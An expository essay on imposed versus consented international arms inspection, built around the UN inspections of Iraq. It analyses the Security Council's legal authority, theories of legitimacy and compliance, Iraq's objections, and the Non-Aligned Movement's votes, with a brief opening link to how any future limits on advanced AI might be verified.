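# Imposed and consented arms inspection: legitimacy, compliance and the prospects for AI verification

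## What is the difference between imposed and consented inspection, and why might it affect obedience?

In international arms inspection, an outside body sends officials into a country to check whether its government is keeping to limits on weapons. In an *imposed regime*, the UN Security Council orders the inspection under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace, and the order binds the inspected state without its specific agreement. Iraq is the main case. The Council created UNSCOM in 1991 and its successor UNMOVIC in 1999 to search Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear side. In a *consented regime*, the state accepts inspection by joining a treaty or signing an agreement with an inspecting agency. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons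 (OPCW) do most of their ordinary work this way.

A common claim is that states cooperate more steadily with inspectors they have agreed to admit than with inspectors imposed on them. This matters for AI because any international limit on advanced AI would need a way to check that governments comply, and its designers would have to decide whose authority the inspectors act under. The claim is hard to test, partly because the line between imposed and consented authority is not clear.

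### Two inspectors at two gates

An UNMOVIC inspector at an Iraqi factory in December 2002 got her powers from Resolution 1441, which the Security Council had adopted unanimously the month before (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). If Iraq had never declared the factory, the guards learned of the inspection when she arrived. Her team could enter any building, including underground rooms and presidential sites, and could halt ground and air movement around the site so that nothing left it. They could question an engineer with no Iraqi official in the room, or take the engineer and family abroad for questioning. They could also destroy prohibited weapons and carry documents out of the country without having their bags searched.

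Turning her away would have breached a binding Council decision and counted as a "further material breach" of Iraq's earlier obligations. UNMOVIC's chairman had to report any interference immediately, and the Council had undertaken to meet as soon as it got the report. The Council had also reminded Iraq that it had warned of "serious consequences", though its members did not agree on what those were. After the vote, the French representative welcomed the removal of any "automaticity" in the use of force, while the American said that nothing in the text constrained a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions.

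Under an ordinary *safeguards agreement*, a state lets the IAEA check that its nuclear material is not going into weapons. When an inspector visits a nuclear fuel plant under the IAEA's model text, the host government has already consented to her and could have objected and asked for someone else. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes notice periods of at least 24 hours for some routine visits and a week for the others, and remarks that such inspections are hardly surprising. The model agreement does allow a portion of routine visits without notice. Government escorts may accompany the inspector so long as they do not delay her. On a routine visit she may go only to "strategic points" fixed beforehand, a rule that the course notes *International Safeguards* quote. In the IAEA's scheme, these are places where instruments can follow the flow of material through the plant.

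A state that refuses an inspection it has consented to breaches its agreement with the IAEA. The matter then goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can press the government, find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council (a *referral*). After a referral, the Council may order the state to do what could only be requested under the treaty.

IAEA inspectors also worked in Iraq under the Security Council's orders, so the same person could have carried out both imposed and consented inspections with the same training and instruments.

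### Where the Council gets the power

Most of the legal argument over imposed inspection concerns a few articles of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(1) sets out the principle of *sovereign equality*, that all members have the same legal standing. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which seems to cover what a government keeps in its own factories. But the article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and Article 39, which opens that chapter, gives the Security Council the power to determine whether a threat to the peace exists.

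In *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law* (2014), the political scientist Ian Hurd reads Articles 2(7) and 39 together. Finding a threat is a political judgment, and the Council need not show that anyone has broken the law. Once it finds a threat, the matter is by definition no longer domestic. The Council therefore decides when Article 2(7), which is supposed to restrain it, applies.

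The UN Security Council may then order measures short of force under Article 41. The article's examples are economic sanctions and the cutting of communications and diplomatic ties. Inspection is not among them, but the list is open-ended. Article 29 also lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs, and the Council described UNSCOM as one in Resolution 715. Under Article 25, UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions.

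Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail when they conflict with those under any other agreement. On the usual reading, a state could not object to a Council order on the grounds that its safeguards agreement promises it a week's notice. Libya contested a similar point in the 1990s, after the Council imposed sanctions over the bombing of an airliner at Lockerbie. It argued at the International Court of Justice that a convention on air terrorism governed its duties regarding the suspects and that the Council could not lawfully demand something different. According to Hurd, the early documents showed that the judges were divided. The parties then settled and withdrew the case, so the Court never gave a final answer.

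Article 27 sets the voting rule, which objectors find hardest to reconcile with sovereign equality. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. (By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.) A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement against itself. Any other state facing enforcement may speak under Articles 31 and 32, but it has no vote unless it holds a Council seat.

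### How treaties create a right to inspect

The IAEA's Statute lets it apply safeguards "at the request of a State" (IAEA, 2026), but the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement. Under these agreements, governments keep accounts of their nuclear material and report them to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts by measuring a statistical sample of the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

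Accurate accounts of declared material reveal little about undeclared material, and before 1991 Iraq had run a secret programme while under such an agreement. The IAEA could fix some of the weaknesses with its existing powers but needed new legal authority to fix others. In 1997 its Board therefore approved the model *Additional Protocol*, an optional supplement under which a state declares much more about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that inspectors may use this "complementary" access to check for undeclared material or resolve an inconsistency, usually on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice when they are already at the site for other work. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the protocol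 extends access beyond declared sites to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency".

The Agency had to ask each government to sign this text. The Council had a comparable problem with Iraq in 2002, because a 1998 memorandum had set special procedures for eight presidential sites. It granted the inspectors new powers "notwithstanding prior understandings" and declared them binding. In a consented regime, the inspected state has to agree before the terms can get stricter. This seems a more useful way to distinguish the two kinds of inspection than how many places inspectors can enter.

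The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than nuclear safeguards in that membership itself obliges a state to admit inspectors, with no separate agreement to negotiate and no reservations to its articles. Members declare their chemical weapons and relevant industrial plants, and the OPCW inspects them. Any member may also demand a *challenge inspection* of any place on another member's territory. The challenged state may not refuse, but it may manage access, for instance by covering sensitive equipment. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members within twelve hours.

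### A difference of degree

*General consent* is an advance agreement to be bound by what a body later decides, while *specific consent* is agreement to a particular inspection. A state facing a challenge inspection agreed years earlier to the procedure and cannot now object to its result. A state under a UN Security Council order is in a fairly similar position, because every UN member has promised under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out Council decisions it has not yet seen. Iraq, a founding member, had given this general consent. Its case is even harder to classify because it also formally accepted the ceasefire resolution that ordered the inspections, as the Council's president recorded in April 1991.

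Consented inspection can also involve coercion, because governments often sign treaties under pressure from a stronger state. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 while the United States was threatening air strikes. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no equivalent rule for economic or diplomatic pressure.

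The distinction between imposed and consented inspection is still meaningful. A government that gave general consent by accepting the UN Charter in 1945 knew almost nothing about what it might have to open to inspectors in 1991, whereas a safeguards agreement specifies the visits. A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention on ninety days', while the Charter has no withdrawal clause. Being able to withdraw consent gives a government leverage over inspectors that general consent does not.

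### Four complaints that travel together

When a government calls an inspection illegitimate, it may be objecting to the lack of specific consent, unequal treatment, having had no voice in making the rules, or unfair procedure. These problems can occur separately, but treaties tend to avoid several of them at once and Council mandates tend to have several at once. It is therefore easy to attribute to consent an effect that equal treatment, a voice in the rules or fair procedure produced.

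States can consent to inspection without being treated equally. The non-nuclear members of the NPT specifically consented to inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises took on no such duty. Hurd's article gives an example of equal treatment without consent. In Resolution 1373 of 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make terrorist financing a crime and freeze terrorists' assets, a duty none of them had signed up to. Consent and equal treatment are also both different from having a say in the rules. A country that joins an old treaty consents to terms that others wrote. Cuba, which had a Council seat in 1991, spoke and voted against the resolution that sent inspectors to Iraq, but the resolution passed.

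A case from outside arms control illustrates a complaint purely about procedure. After the UN Security Council put a Saudi national named Kadi on a sanctions list, the European Union froze his assets. The European Court of Justice annulled the measure because Kadi had been given no hearing, no reasons and no access to a court. In an inspection, comparable protections would include reasons for choosing a site, protection for military secrets unrelated to the banned weapons, and a known point at which the inspection ends. The Security Council could offer any of these without anyone's consent. They would not remedy unequal treatment, so it matters whether a state's behaviour is driven by that or by a complaint about procedure.

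### Franck's account: what gives a rule its pull

The international lawyer Thomas Franck used the term *compliance pull* for how strongly a rule draws states to obey it because they regard it as legitimate. His *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995) treats legitimacy as a matter of "right process", meaning that states believe a rule is legitimate when those who made and applied it followed procedures the community accepts. Franck names four properties that strengthen this belief.

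*Determinacy* is clarity about what a rule requires. A vague rule makes it easier for a state to interpret away its obligations. Franck's example is Nicaragua's suit against the United States in the 1980s over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep "domestic" matters away from the International Court of Justice and to decide for itself what was domestic, but its lawyers never used the reservation because nobody could plausibly call another country's harbours domestic. The clear wording limited what lawyers were willing to argue, which is less than limiting what a government does. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which ordered Iraq's disarmament, was determinate in parts, such as the ban on ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It was much less clear about how the inspections would end. Iraq could export freely again once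 the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions" on disarmament, which left the Council's members to judge whether it had.

*Symbolic validation* covers the signs and rituals that mark an authority as genuine. Franck points to lightly armed UN peacekeepers, whom much stronger forces usually leave alone because of what the blue helmet stands for. He adds that the symbol loses value once the peacekeepers become a party to the fighting. Inspectors depend on the same kind of symbolic authority.

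*Coherence* means treating like cases alike and making exceptions only on a principle that others can recognise. Giving trade preferences to the least developed countries is coherent because the exception serves the purpose of the general rule, whereas forgiving the debts of countries whose names begin with A to M would not be. Whether singling out Iraq was coherent depends on the principle behind it. In the preamble to Resolution 687, the Council cited the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's past use of chemical weapons and its unprovoked missile attacks. These grounds could at least apply to another state, though a sceptic would reply that they could never apply to a state with a veto.

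*Adherence* is the connection between a single rule and the higher rules about how to make rules. Franck thinks this is why Council resolutions start by reciting the Charter and earlier resolutions. Resolution 1441, for example, starts by recalling ten earlier resolutions.

Franck leaves consent off the list and treats it as background, among the basic principles of the community of states. These hold that states are equal, that only consent can restrict their sovereignty, that consent binds, and that joining the community brings duties of its own. He adds that the duty to keep treaties cannot itself rest on consent, since a promise to keep promises would need another promise behind it. An objecting state can appeal to the principle that only consent restricts sovereignty, and the Council can appeal to the duties that come with membership. Because consent is not on the list, a clear, consistent,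 well-grounded Council order could in theory exert a stronger pull toward compliance than a vague treaty that a state freely signed.

### Hurd's three reasons for obeying

Franck's properties belong to the rule, whereas Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), asks why a state obeys it. The state may fear punishment (coercion), calculate that obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or believe that the rule or the institution ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Legitimacy in this sense is a belief, and Hurd makes no claim that the rule is just. He admits that treating a state as a single actor with beliefs is a contentious simplification.

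Coercion and self-interest can look alike because both involve weighing gains and losses. Hurd distinguishes them by their results. Coercion leaves a state worse off than before, while a self-interested state ends up better off than on any other path open to it, even if others have closed off some paths. This test is awkward to apply to Iraq because the answer depends on the starting point. Disarming in exchange for oil exports was better for Iraq than continued sanctions, but worse than its position in July 1990, before the sanctions existed.

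Consent does not guarantee legitimacy. Hurd notes that the citizens in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* join society by consent, but he still classes their order as coercive because fear drove them to join and keeps them obedient. Many governments that people now accept as legitimate also began by ruling through force. An imposed inspection might therefore earn acceptance in time, and a treaty signed under threat might never do so.

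All three motives produce the same behaviour, so a high rate of compliance cannot show why states comply. A uranium-exporting country that opens its plants every year may believe in the NPT, may want to keep its customers, or may fear what its allies would do if it stopped. Asking officials why they comply helps a little, but they have reasons to present themselves as principled or hard-headed. Excuses also help a little, because a government that breaks a rule and argues that it did not is at least treating the rule as something others respect. Hurd finds none of these methods conclusive, but he also rejects the common fallback of assuming coercion or self-interest until someone proves otherwise, because those motives need evidence too. Compliance records alone also cannot show that consent improves behaviour, since the states that join a treaty may be the ones that already meant to obey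 it.

We can tell the motives apart when the threats, the rewards or the manner of inspection change, because the three kinds of state should then react differently. The predictions about threats and rewards follow fairly directly from Hurd's account, and the predictions about procedure come from adding Franck's idea of right process to it.

| Main reason for obeying | If threats weaken | If rewards end | If procedures become more respectful |
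|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Cooperation falls, first where inspectors are not looking | Little change while the threat lasts | Little change, or the state exploits the extra room |
| Self-interest | Little change while cooperation still pays | Cooperation stops or becomes a bargaining chip | Improvement only if the new procedures lower the cost |
| Legitimacy | Little change | Access continues, unless the state thinks the other side broke its word | Improvement, including help that nobody demanded |

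In real inspections, the possible reasons for compliance rarely change one at a time. When the Security Council's members disagree, the threat of force and the hope of sanctions relief may fade together. More respectful procedures often let inspectors see less, so a self-interested government with something to hide will welcome them as much as a government that had felt insulted. The best evidence on whether respect itself affects compliance therefore comes from cases where procedures become more respectful without reducing access. Beliefs about legitimacy can also make a government less likely to comply. Hurd points out that such beliefs sometimes lead people to break a law, and a government that thinks an order is unlawful may refuse it even when refusing does the government real harm.

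The kind of cooperation required also matters. Hurd argues that coercion suits tasks that people can do without enthusiasm, but that it breeds resentment, which makes them harder to coerce the next time. Opening a gate is such a task, but handing over a file that the inspectors did not know existed requires more willingness. The Security Council demanded both kinds of cooperation in Resolution 1441, which told Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively".

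## What did Iraq object to, and were its objections sound?

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms for formally ending the war over Kuwait. Iraq had to respect a border that a UN commission would mark out, pay compensation from its oil income, and return prisoners and looted property. It also had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material usable in a nuclear weapon. UNSCOM and the IAEA would find these, destroy or remove them, and then monitor Iraq to prevent it from acquiring them again. The trade embargo that the Council had imposed in August 1990 would mostly stay in place in the meantime.

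Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, replied three days later. Almost all of his letter to the UN, titled *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991) in its Spanish version, is protest, but in the last lines he writes that Iraq has no alternative but to accept.

Most of Iraq's later arguments appear in this letter. Hussein called the resolution an unprecedented attack on Iraq's sovereignty and objected in particular that the Council had fixed a border which the two neighbours ought to negotiate. He wrote that Iraq alone had to disarm while Israel kept its nuclear weapons, even though the Council's Resolution 487 of 1981 had called on Israel to put its nuclear plants under international safeguards. He also objected that Iraq had no clear part in the consultations on carrying out the resolution, and that sanctions would last for an unspecified time and end at the discretion of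 a few influential Council members. In his view, the Council had become a puppet of the United States.

Two statements in the letter were untrue. Hussein wrote that Iraq applied every provision of the NPT, although it had spent years on a secret nuclear weapons programme. He also wrote that Iraq had not resorted to weapons of mass destruction, although it had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. But a government can lie about its weapons and still be right about how the Council treated it, so each complaint has to be assessed separately.

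### From protest to bargaining

In August 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment, the Council passed Resolution 707. It demanded a full account of every banned programme, unrestricted access, freedom for UNSCOM to fly over the country, and a halt to nearly all nuclear work. Hussein's reply, Iraq's *Lettre datée du 1er septembre 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1991), calls the resolution unjustified. He insisted that Iraq had already disclosed everything and asked what more anyone expected of it. He pointed out that a halt to all nuclear activity went beyond Resolution 687, but added that Iraq had none left to halt. He also argued that Resolution 687 gave Iraq rights as well as duties, and that the Council was deliberately ignoring those rights.

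Iraq's most important right was the promise in paragraph 22 to end the ban on its exports after disarmament, which soon became part of the dispute over monitoring. The Council approved long-term monitoring plans in Resolution 715 in October 1991, and the next month Iraq's foreign minister wrote that they were unlawful. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, told the Council in March 1992 that Iraq's position amounted to a rejection and had produced "an impasse", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi Defiance Raises UN Hackles*.

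Iraq kept to this position until November 1993, but its reasons shifted. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) reproduces a statement that General Amer, the head of Iraq's military industries, read to an inspection team that April. He said Iraq would discuss Resolution 715 only in connection with paragraph 22. This is a bargaining position, because if the monitoring plans really were unlawful, lifting the oil embargo would not have made them lawful.

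Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, made the fullest case for a bargain when he addressed the Council in November 1992. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand One Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1992), he told members that Iraq had received 46 inspection teams and 884 inspections, 237 of them without notice. He said inspectors had destroyed 9,983 pieces of weaponry in the previous eight months alone, yet the embargo had not changed. He concluded that it would stay whatever Iraq did, because certain influential governments wanted it to. The next day, he told the Council that Iraq accepted verification in principle if the Council would guarantee respect for Iraq's sovereignty. He also said that some inspection teams were professional and got Iraq's full help, while others came to provoke a crisis.

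In October 1997 Iraq objected more narrowly, ordering UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave. By 2002 its objections had broadened again. Sabri (2002), in *Iraq Letter to UN Secretary-General, November 13*, agreed as foreign minister to "deal with resolution 1441, despite its bad contents". Ten days later he sent a second letter, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), which objected to the resolution almost paragraph by paragraph. He opposed the inspectors' new interview powers and what he saw as traps. Inspectors had to report even minor interference at once, and, as he read it, a mere omission from thousands of pages of declarations would count as a "material breach". He misread this last provision. It used "and" to join false statements and omissions to a failure to cooperate, so an omission alone was probably not enough.

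### Did the Council have the right?

The complaint about sovereignty is legally weak. Article 2(7) gives no protection against Chapter VII enforcement, and weapons that a state has promised other states not to build are hardly a domestic matter. Iraq's best reply is that Article 25 binds members to carry out Council decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", which some lawyers take to mean that members must obey only decisions that respect the Charter. In 1995 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed that the Charter limits what the Council may do, but they left the Council wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace and how to respond. Disarming a state that has just invaded and annexed its neighbour seems well within that discretion.

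The Council's members also had a practical answer. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador, told the UN Security Council in 1992 that without long-term monitoring nobody could be certain that Iraq would not start the whole process again, a risk that Iraq's neighbours had reason to care about.

Iraq had a better case in 2002, when Sabri argued that the Council was stretching Article 39 because the supposed threat to the peace rested on weapons that did not exist. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles, so he was largely right about the facts. That does not make Resolution 1441 unlawful, since the Council has to judge threats on what it knows at the time, and Iraq's earlier concealment had given the Council good reason for suspicion. But it does show the risk of having no court that routinely reviews the Council's judgment.

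Sabri also complained that no disarmament convention allowed inspectors to interview people without their government present. He had a point about ordinary practice: under the Chemical Weapons Convention, representatives of the inspected state attend such interviews. But because of Article 103, the usual treaty standard could not limit the Council. (The article only settles conflicts between obligations. It does not give the Council any power that it lacks elsewhere in the Charter.)

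The common reply to Iraq, that the Council was only holding it to promises it had already made, is true for nuclear weapons but much less true for the Council's other demands.

| Weapons | What Iraq had promised before April 1991 | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Under the NPT, not to make them, and to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA | Removal of weapons-usable material, much wider inspection and, from August 1991, a halt to nearly all nuclear work |
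| Biological | Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, not to use them; it had signed but not ratified the treaty banning possession | Destruction and inspection |
| Chemical | Under the Geneva Protocol, not to use them | A ban on possession, with destruction and inspection |
| Missiles with a range over 150 km | Nothing | A ban on possession, with destruction and inspection |

Many states could lawfully own chemical weapons in 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. The legal case for making Iraq give up its chemical weapons and missiles therefore rests almost entirely on the Security Council's authority. Iraq's only prior agreement was the general consent it gave by joining the UN.

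Hussein was also right that Resolution 707 went further than Resolution 687, but the Council could lawfully do this because each resolution was a new decision under Chapter VII. Resolution 715 added less than Iraq claimed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, reminded the Council in 1992 that Iraq had accepted Resolution 687, whose paragraph 12 already required Iraq to accept a plan for monitoring its nuclear activities.

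### Did Iraq really consent?

At the 1992 meeting, the Council's president stated that Iraq had signified its "unconditional acceptance" of Resolution 687, citing Iraq's letter of 6 April 1991. When Iraq sent that letter, foreign troops held part of southern Iraq, the embargo had shut off its oil exports, and the formal ceasefire depended on Iraq's answer. This raises the question of whether an acceptance made under such pressure is binding.

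Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which voids treaties obtained by unlawful force, does not help Iraq, for two reasons. First, it applies to treaties, and Resolution 687 was an order that bound Iraq under Article 25 of the UN Charter whether or not Iraq accepted it, although the ceasefire depended on acceptance. Second, the Security Council had authorised force against Iraq in Resolution 678, so the pressure did not violate the Charter. Hussein disputed the second point, arguing that the coalition had abused its authorisation by destroying power stations, water systems and bridges. Even if some of the bombing was unlawful, it would be hard to show that the unlawful part led Iraq to accept.

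Article 75 adds that the Convention's rules do not affect treaty obligations that an aggressor incurs because of lawful measures against its aggression. Without such a rule, a defeated aggressor could disown the peace terms on the ground that its defeat had forced it to accept them. Applying the article to Iraq raises a small technical difficulty, because the Council's resolution on the invasion found a "breach of international peace and security" and did not use the word "aggression", though few governments doubted that the invasion was an act of aggression.

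In any case, Iraq could not safely have argued that coercion made its acceptance of April 1991 void, because that would have made its legal defence against invasion much weaker. In his letter of 23 November 2002, Sabri wrote that the formal ceasefire had begun when Iraq gave notice of that acceptance, so the old authorisation to use force had lapsed and the United States needed a new one.

The coercion does matter to whether Iraq regarded the order as legitimate. Hussein wrote at length that it was illegitimate. His letter binds Iraq, but it is not evidence that Iraq specifically consented to inspection, as a state does when it negotiates a safeguards agreement.

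### Israel

The facts behind Iraq's complaint of a double standard are mostly correct. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel did not do so, and the Council never tried to force it to. Ten years later the Council cited Iraq's "unprovoked attacks" with ballistic missiles as a reason for disarming it. Hussein pointed out that these attacks were on Israel, which had bombed the reactor.

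The two cases differ legally. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII in 1981, and "calls upon" is weaker than the orders it gave Iraq. Israel had never joined the NPT, while Iraq had joined and cheated. Hungary's representative gave the bluntest reply in 1992, saying that Iraq would not be in this situation if it had respected the rights of its southern neighbour. He also described the war as partly an "equitable punishment", which helped the Council's case less, since its resolutions were supposed to restore security, not to punish.

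Iraq relied heavily on paragraph 14 of Resolution 687, which mentions a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Aziz accused the Council of ignoring it while Israel and Iran built up their arsenals, and by 2002 Sabri was calling it an obligation on the Council. The paragraph creates no such obligation, since in it the Council only notes that Iraq's disarmament represents "steps towards the goal" of such a zone. Blix, by contrast, told the Council that this goal made Iraq's full cooperation all the more desirable.

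None of this excused Iraq from disarming, because the Council's failure to act against one state does not release another from a binding order. But the objection still holds as a complaint about fairness. The Council used Chapter VII against Iraq and not Israel partly because the United States could veto any enforcement against Israel. In Franck's terms this is a failure of coherence, since the exception was based on an alliance, not on a principle that Iraq could be expected to recognise. This inconsistency probably reduced the order's compliance pull among governments that were watching.

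### A hearing, but little say

Iraq's complaint about consultation is partly right. Its representatives could address the Council, and Aziz did so in March and November 1992. But the president opened the November meeting by reading out an agreed statement that Iraq had complied only "selectively and then partially", hours before Aziz spoke. The next day, after Aziz's second speech, members consulted for less than an hour and then rejected his "threats, allegations and attacks" in full. This was less arbitrary than it looks, because members had already studied Iraq's written arguments and the inspectors' reports, but the hearing could not easily have changed the result.

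Iraq's role in carrying out the resolution varied. It had a seat on the commission that marked out the border but stopped attending in 1992, saying that nobody there listened to it. On compensation, Aziz protested that Iraq had no representative in the body that decided the claims against it. The objection was serious, and he linked it to the ordinary legal principle that a party facing a claim should be able to contest the proof.

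On weapons, Ekéus offered limited consultation. He said that once Iraq acknowledged Resolution 715, UNSCOM could work out how far to accommodate Iraq's "legitimate concerns". He would not negotiate before that, because Iraq wanted to interpret sovereignty, dignity and national security for itself and to limit the inspectors accordingly. The American representative also insisted that Baghdad could not decide what the Council had meant. Their position seems right for an inspection of a government that was hiding weapons. But the Council could still have let Iraq appeal to a neutral body over a particular site or document, which might have separated Iraq's real security worries from its excuses.

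### Sanctions with no fixed end

Iraq's soundest complaint was about sanctions, but when Aziz made it, Iraq plainly had not earned relief. Blix reported at the same meeting that Iraq had made a political decision not to reveal where it had bought its nuclear equipment. Ekéus found it "well-nigh inconceivable" that Iraq had destroyed every record of programmes that had cost billions of dollars. Russia's representative noted that Iraq had repeatedly claimed to have disclosed everything, and that later inspections had kept finding more.

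Sabri's 2002 letter has the same weakness. To argue that disarmament had ended long ago, he quoted a June 1995 report in which UNSCOM said it was confident that it had a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes. The quoted sentence did not cover biological weapons, and within two months of the report Iraq had admitted to an offensive biological programme.

The design of the sanctions was still a problem, because even a favourable report from the inspectors would not have released Iraq automatically. Ekéus told the Council that he trusted it would give "prime importance" to his assessment and Blix's, but he accepted that it would consider other information too. Lifting the embargo needed a new decision, which any one permanent member could block. The veto usually protects a state from Council action, but here it could keep sanctions in place after most members wanted to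 end them.

Iraq could reasonably doubt that full cooperation would bring the sanctions relief it had been promised. Paragraph 22 did not require a change of government, but President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

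Aziz added that the embargo was killing children, and called it genocide. British and American representatives answered that the Council had offered to let Iraq sell some oil for food and medicine, and that Iraq had refused. Iraq replied that the terms were designed to interfere in its internal affairs. Both sides contributed to the harm the embargo did, which fell mainly on people who had no control over the weapons.

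### Did the Council serve one power?

The Security Council's voting record does not fit Iraq's description of it as an American puppet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council adopted 39 resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002, all but seven unanimously. Venezuela's representative told Aziz that it was wrong and dangerous to blame a few permanent members, since the whole Council had acted under Article 25 on behalf of the international community. Unanimity alone does not prove that the Council was independent, because members may vote with a powerful state out of fear or for favours, as Sabri alleged. Members' disagreements with the United States are better evidence. China, France and Russia all abstained on the resolution that created UNMOVIC in 1999. In 2002 the same three issued a joint statement that Resolution 1441 did not automatically permit force, and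 in 2003 the United States could not get the Council to endorse its invasion.

On 23 October 1997 five Security Council members, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution that threatened travel restrictions on Iraqi officials. Iraq then ordered the American inspectors out, and on 12 November all fifteen members voted to impose the restrictions. Iraq had some sympathy on the Council over the severity of the measures, but lost it when it tried to choose inspectors by nationality.

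A narrower version of the complaint is sound. The United States could keep the sanctions in place with its vote alone, and the inspections depended on its aircraft, staff and intelligence. The reliance on US intelligence raised a separate and more serious question.

### Spying through UNSCOM

Aziz complained in 1992 that inspectors were using American U-2 aircraft and foreign helicopters to spy on Iraq. He offered Iraqi helicopters and proposed planes from a neutral country instead. He also said the teams chose sites from biased reports supplied by intelligence agencies. The Council had authorised the flights, and Ekéus praised his staff as professionals who were intrusive because Iraq did not cooperate. Aziz had no published proof that anyone was misusing the material.

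The arrangement did make misuse easy. UNSCOM supported only 50 of the 140 posts listed in its June 1993 report. Governments lent the other staff, who would return to their national employers after three to twelve months. By the time of the report, U-2 aircraft had flown 141 missions over Iraq.

The stronger evidence came later. From 1996 UNSCOM listened to Iraqi communications, with American, British and Israeli help, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In early 1999 the *Washington Post* and other American newspapers, relying on US officials, reported that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM's monitoring system as cover for equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications, apparently without telling UNSCOM. The US government acknowledged giving the inspectors intelligence support but said the support was for disarmament. In 2002 Ekéus, who had left UNSCOM in 1997, told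 Swedish radio that the United States and others had tried to use inspections for their own ends, including finding out where Saddam Hussein was. Sabri cited this interview in his letter.

There is therefore good evidence that a member state used UNSCOM to collect intelligence unrelated to its mandate, though the details come mostly from newspapers and former officials. This evidence does not show that UNSCOM was a front for spying from the beginning. Nor can the spying explain why Iraq hid weapons in 1991, years before the operations for which there is evidence.

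Spying is also the clearest example in this case of the *transparency-security trade-off*, the problem that inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs to attack. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the day after the inspectors left, and Sabri wrote that the targets included sites UNSCOM had been monitoring. Even a government with no banned weapons left would have had a reason to keep inspectors away from its communications and its leaders' movements.

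Sabri argued that the spying violated Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments and governments to influence UN staff. It was unclear whether the article covered inspectors on loan from governments. When the Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it specified that UNMOVIC's personnel would be international civil servants subject to Article 100. This addressed part of Iraq's complaint without conceding that Iraq was right. Governments could still suggest which sites to search and whom to interview. Sabri objected that they would face no consequences if their information was false, but inspectors with no intelligence service of their own could hardly have done their work without such information.

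## What did the Non-Aligned Movement object to, and what did it accept?

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) traces its principles to conferences of African, Asian and other states at Bandung in 1955 and Belgrade in 1961. It now has about 120 members, most of them developing countries, and no permanent secretariat. Its positions come from summits every few years and ministers' meetings in between, where governments agree on long final documents by consensus. Both Iraq and Kuwait are members, which probably explains why the Movement's texts on their conflict are so short and careful. A consensus text mostly shows what no member was willing to block, so Security Council votes, and the reasons governments gave for them, are better evidence of what particular governments thought.

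### The vote on resolution 687

In April 1991 seven of the Council's fifteen members belonged to the Movement. Four of them voted for Resolution 687, Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and got twelve. Only eight came from outside the Movement, so the four non-aligned supporters could have defeated it by abstaining together.

The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1991) contains all seven governments' explanations.

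| State | Vote | On disarming Iraq | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Against | A legitimate goal, but wrong to impose on one state | Border, compensation, sanctions, foreign troops in Iraq |
| Yemen | Abstained | Wanted a ban for the whole region; disarming Iraq alone would favour Israel | Border, compensation, sanctions, open-ended powers for the coalition |
| Ecuador | Abstained | "Essentially constructive" | Border |
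| India | For | No direct objection, but opposed imposing regional security arrangements | Sanctions on civilian goods |
| Zimbabwe | For | Would have preferred measures for the whole region | Sanctions on civilian goods |
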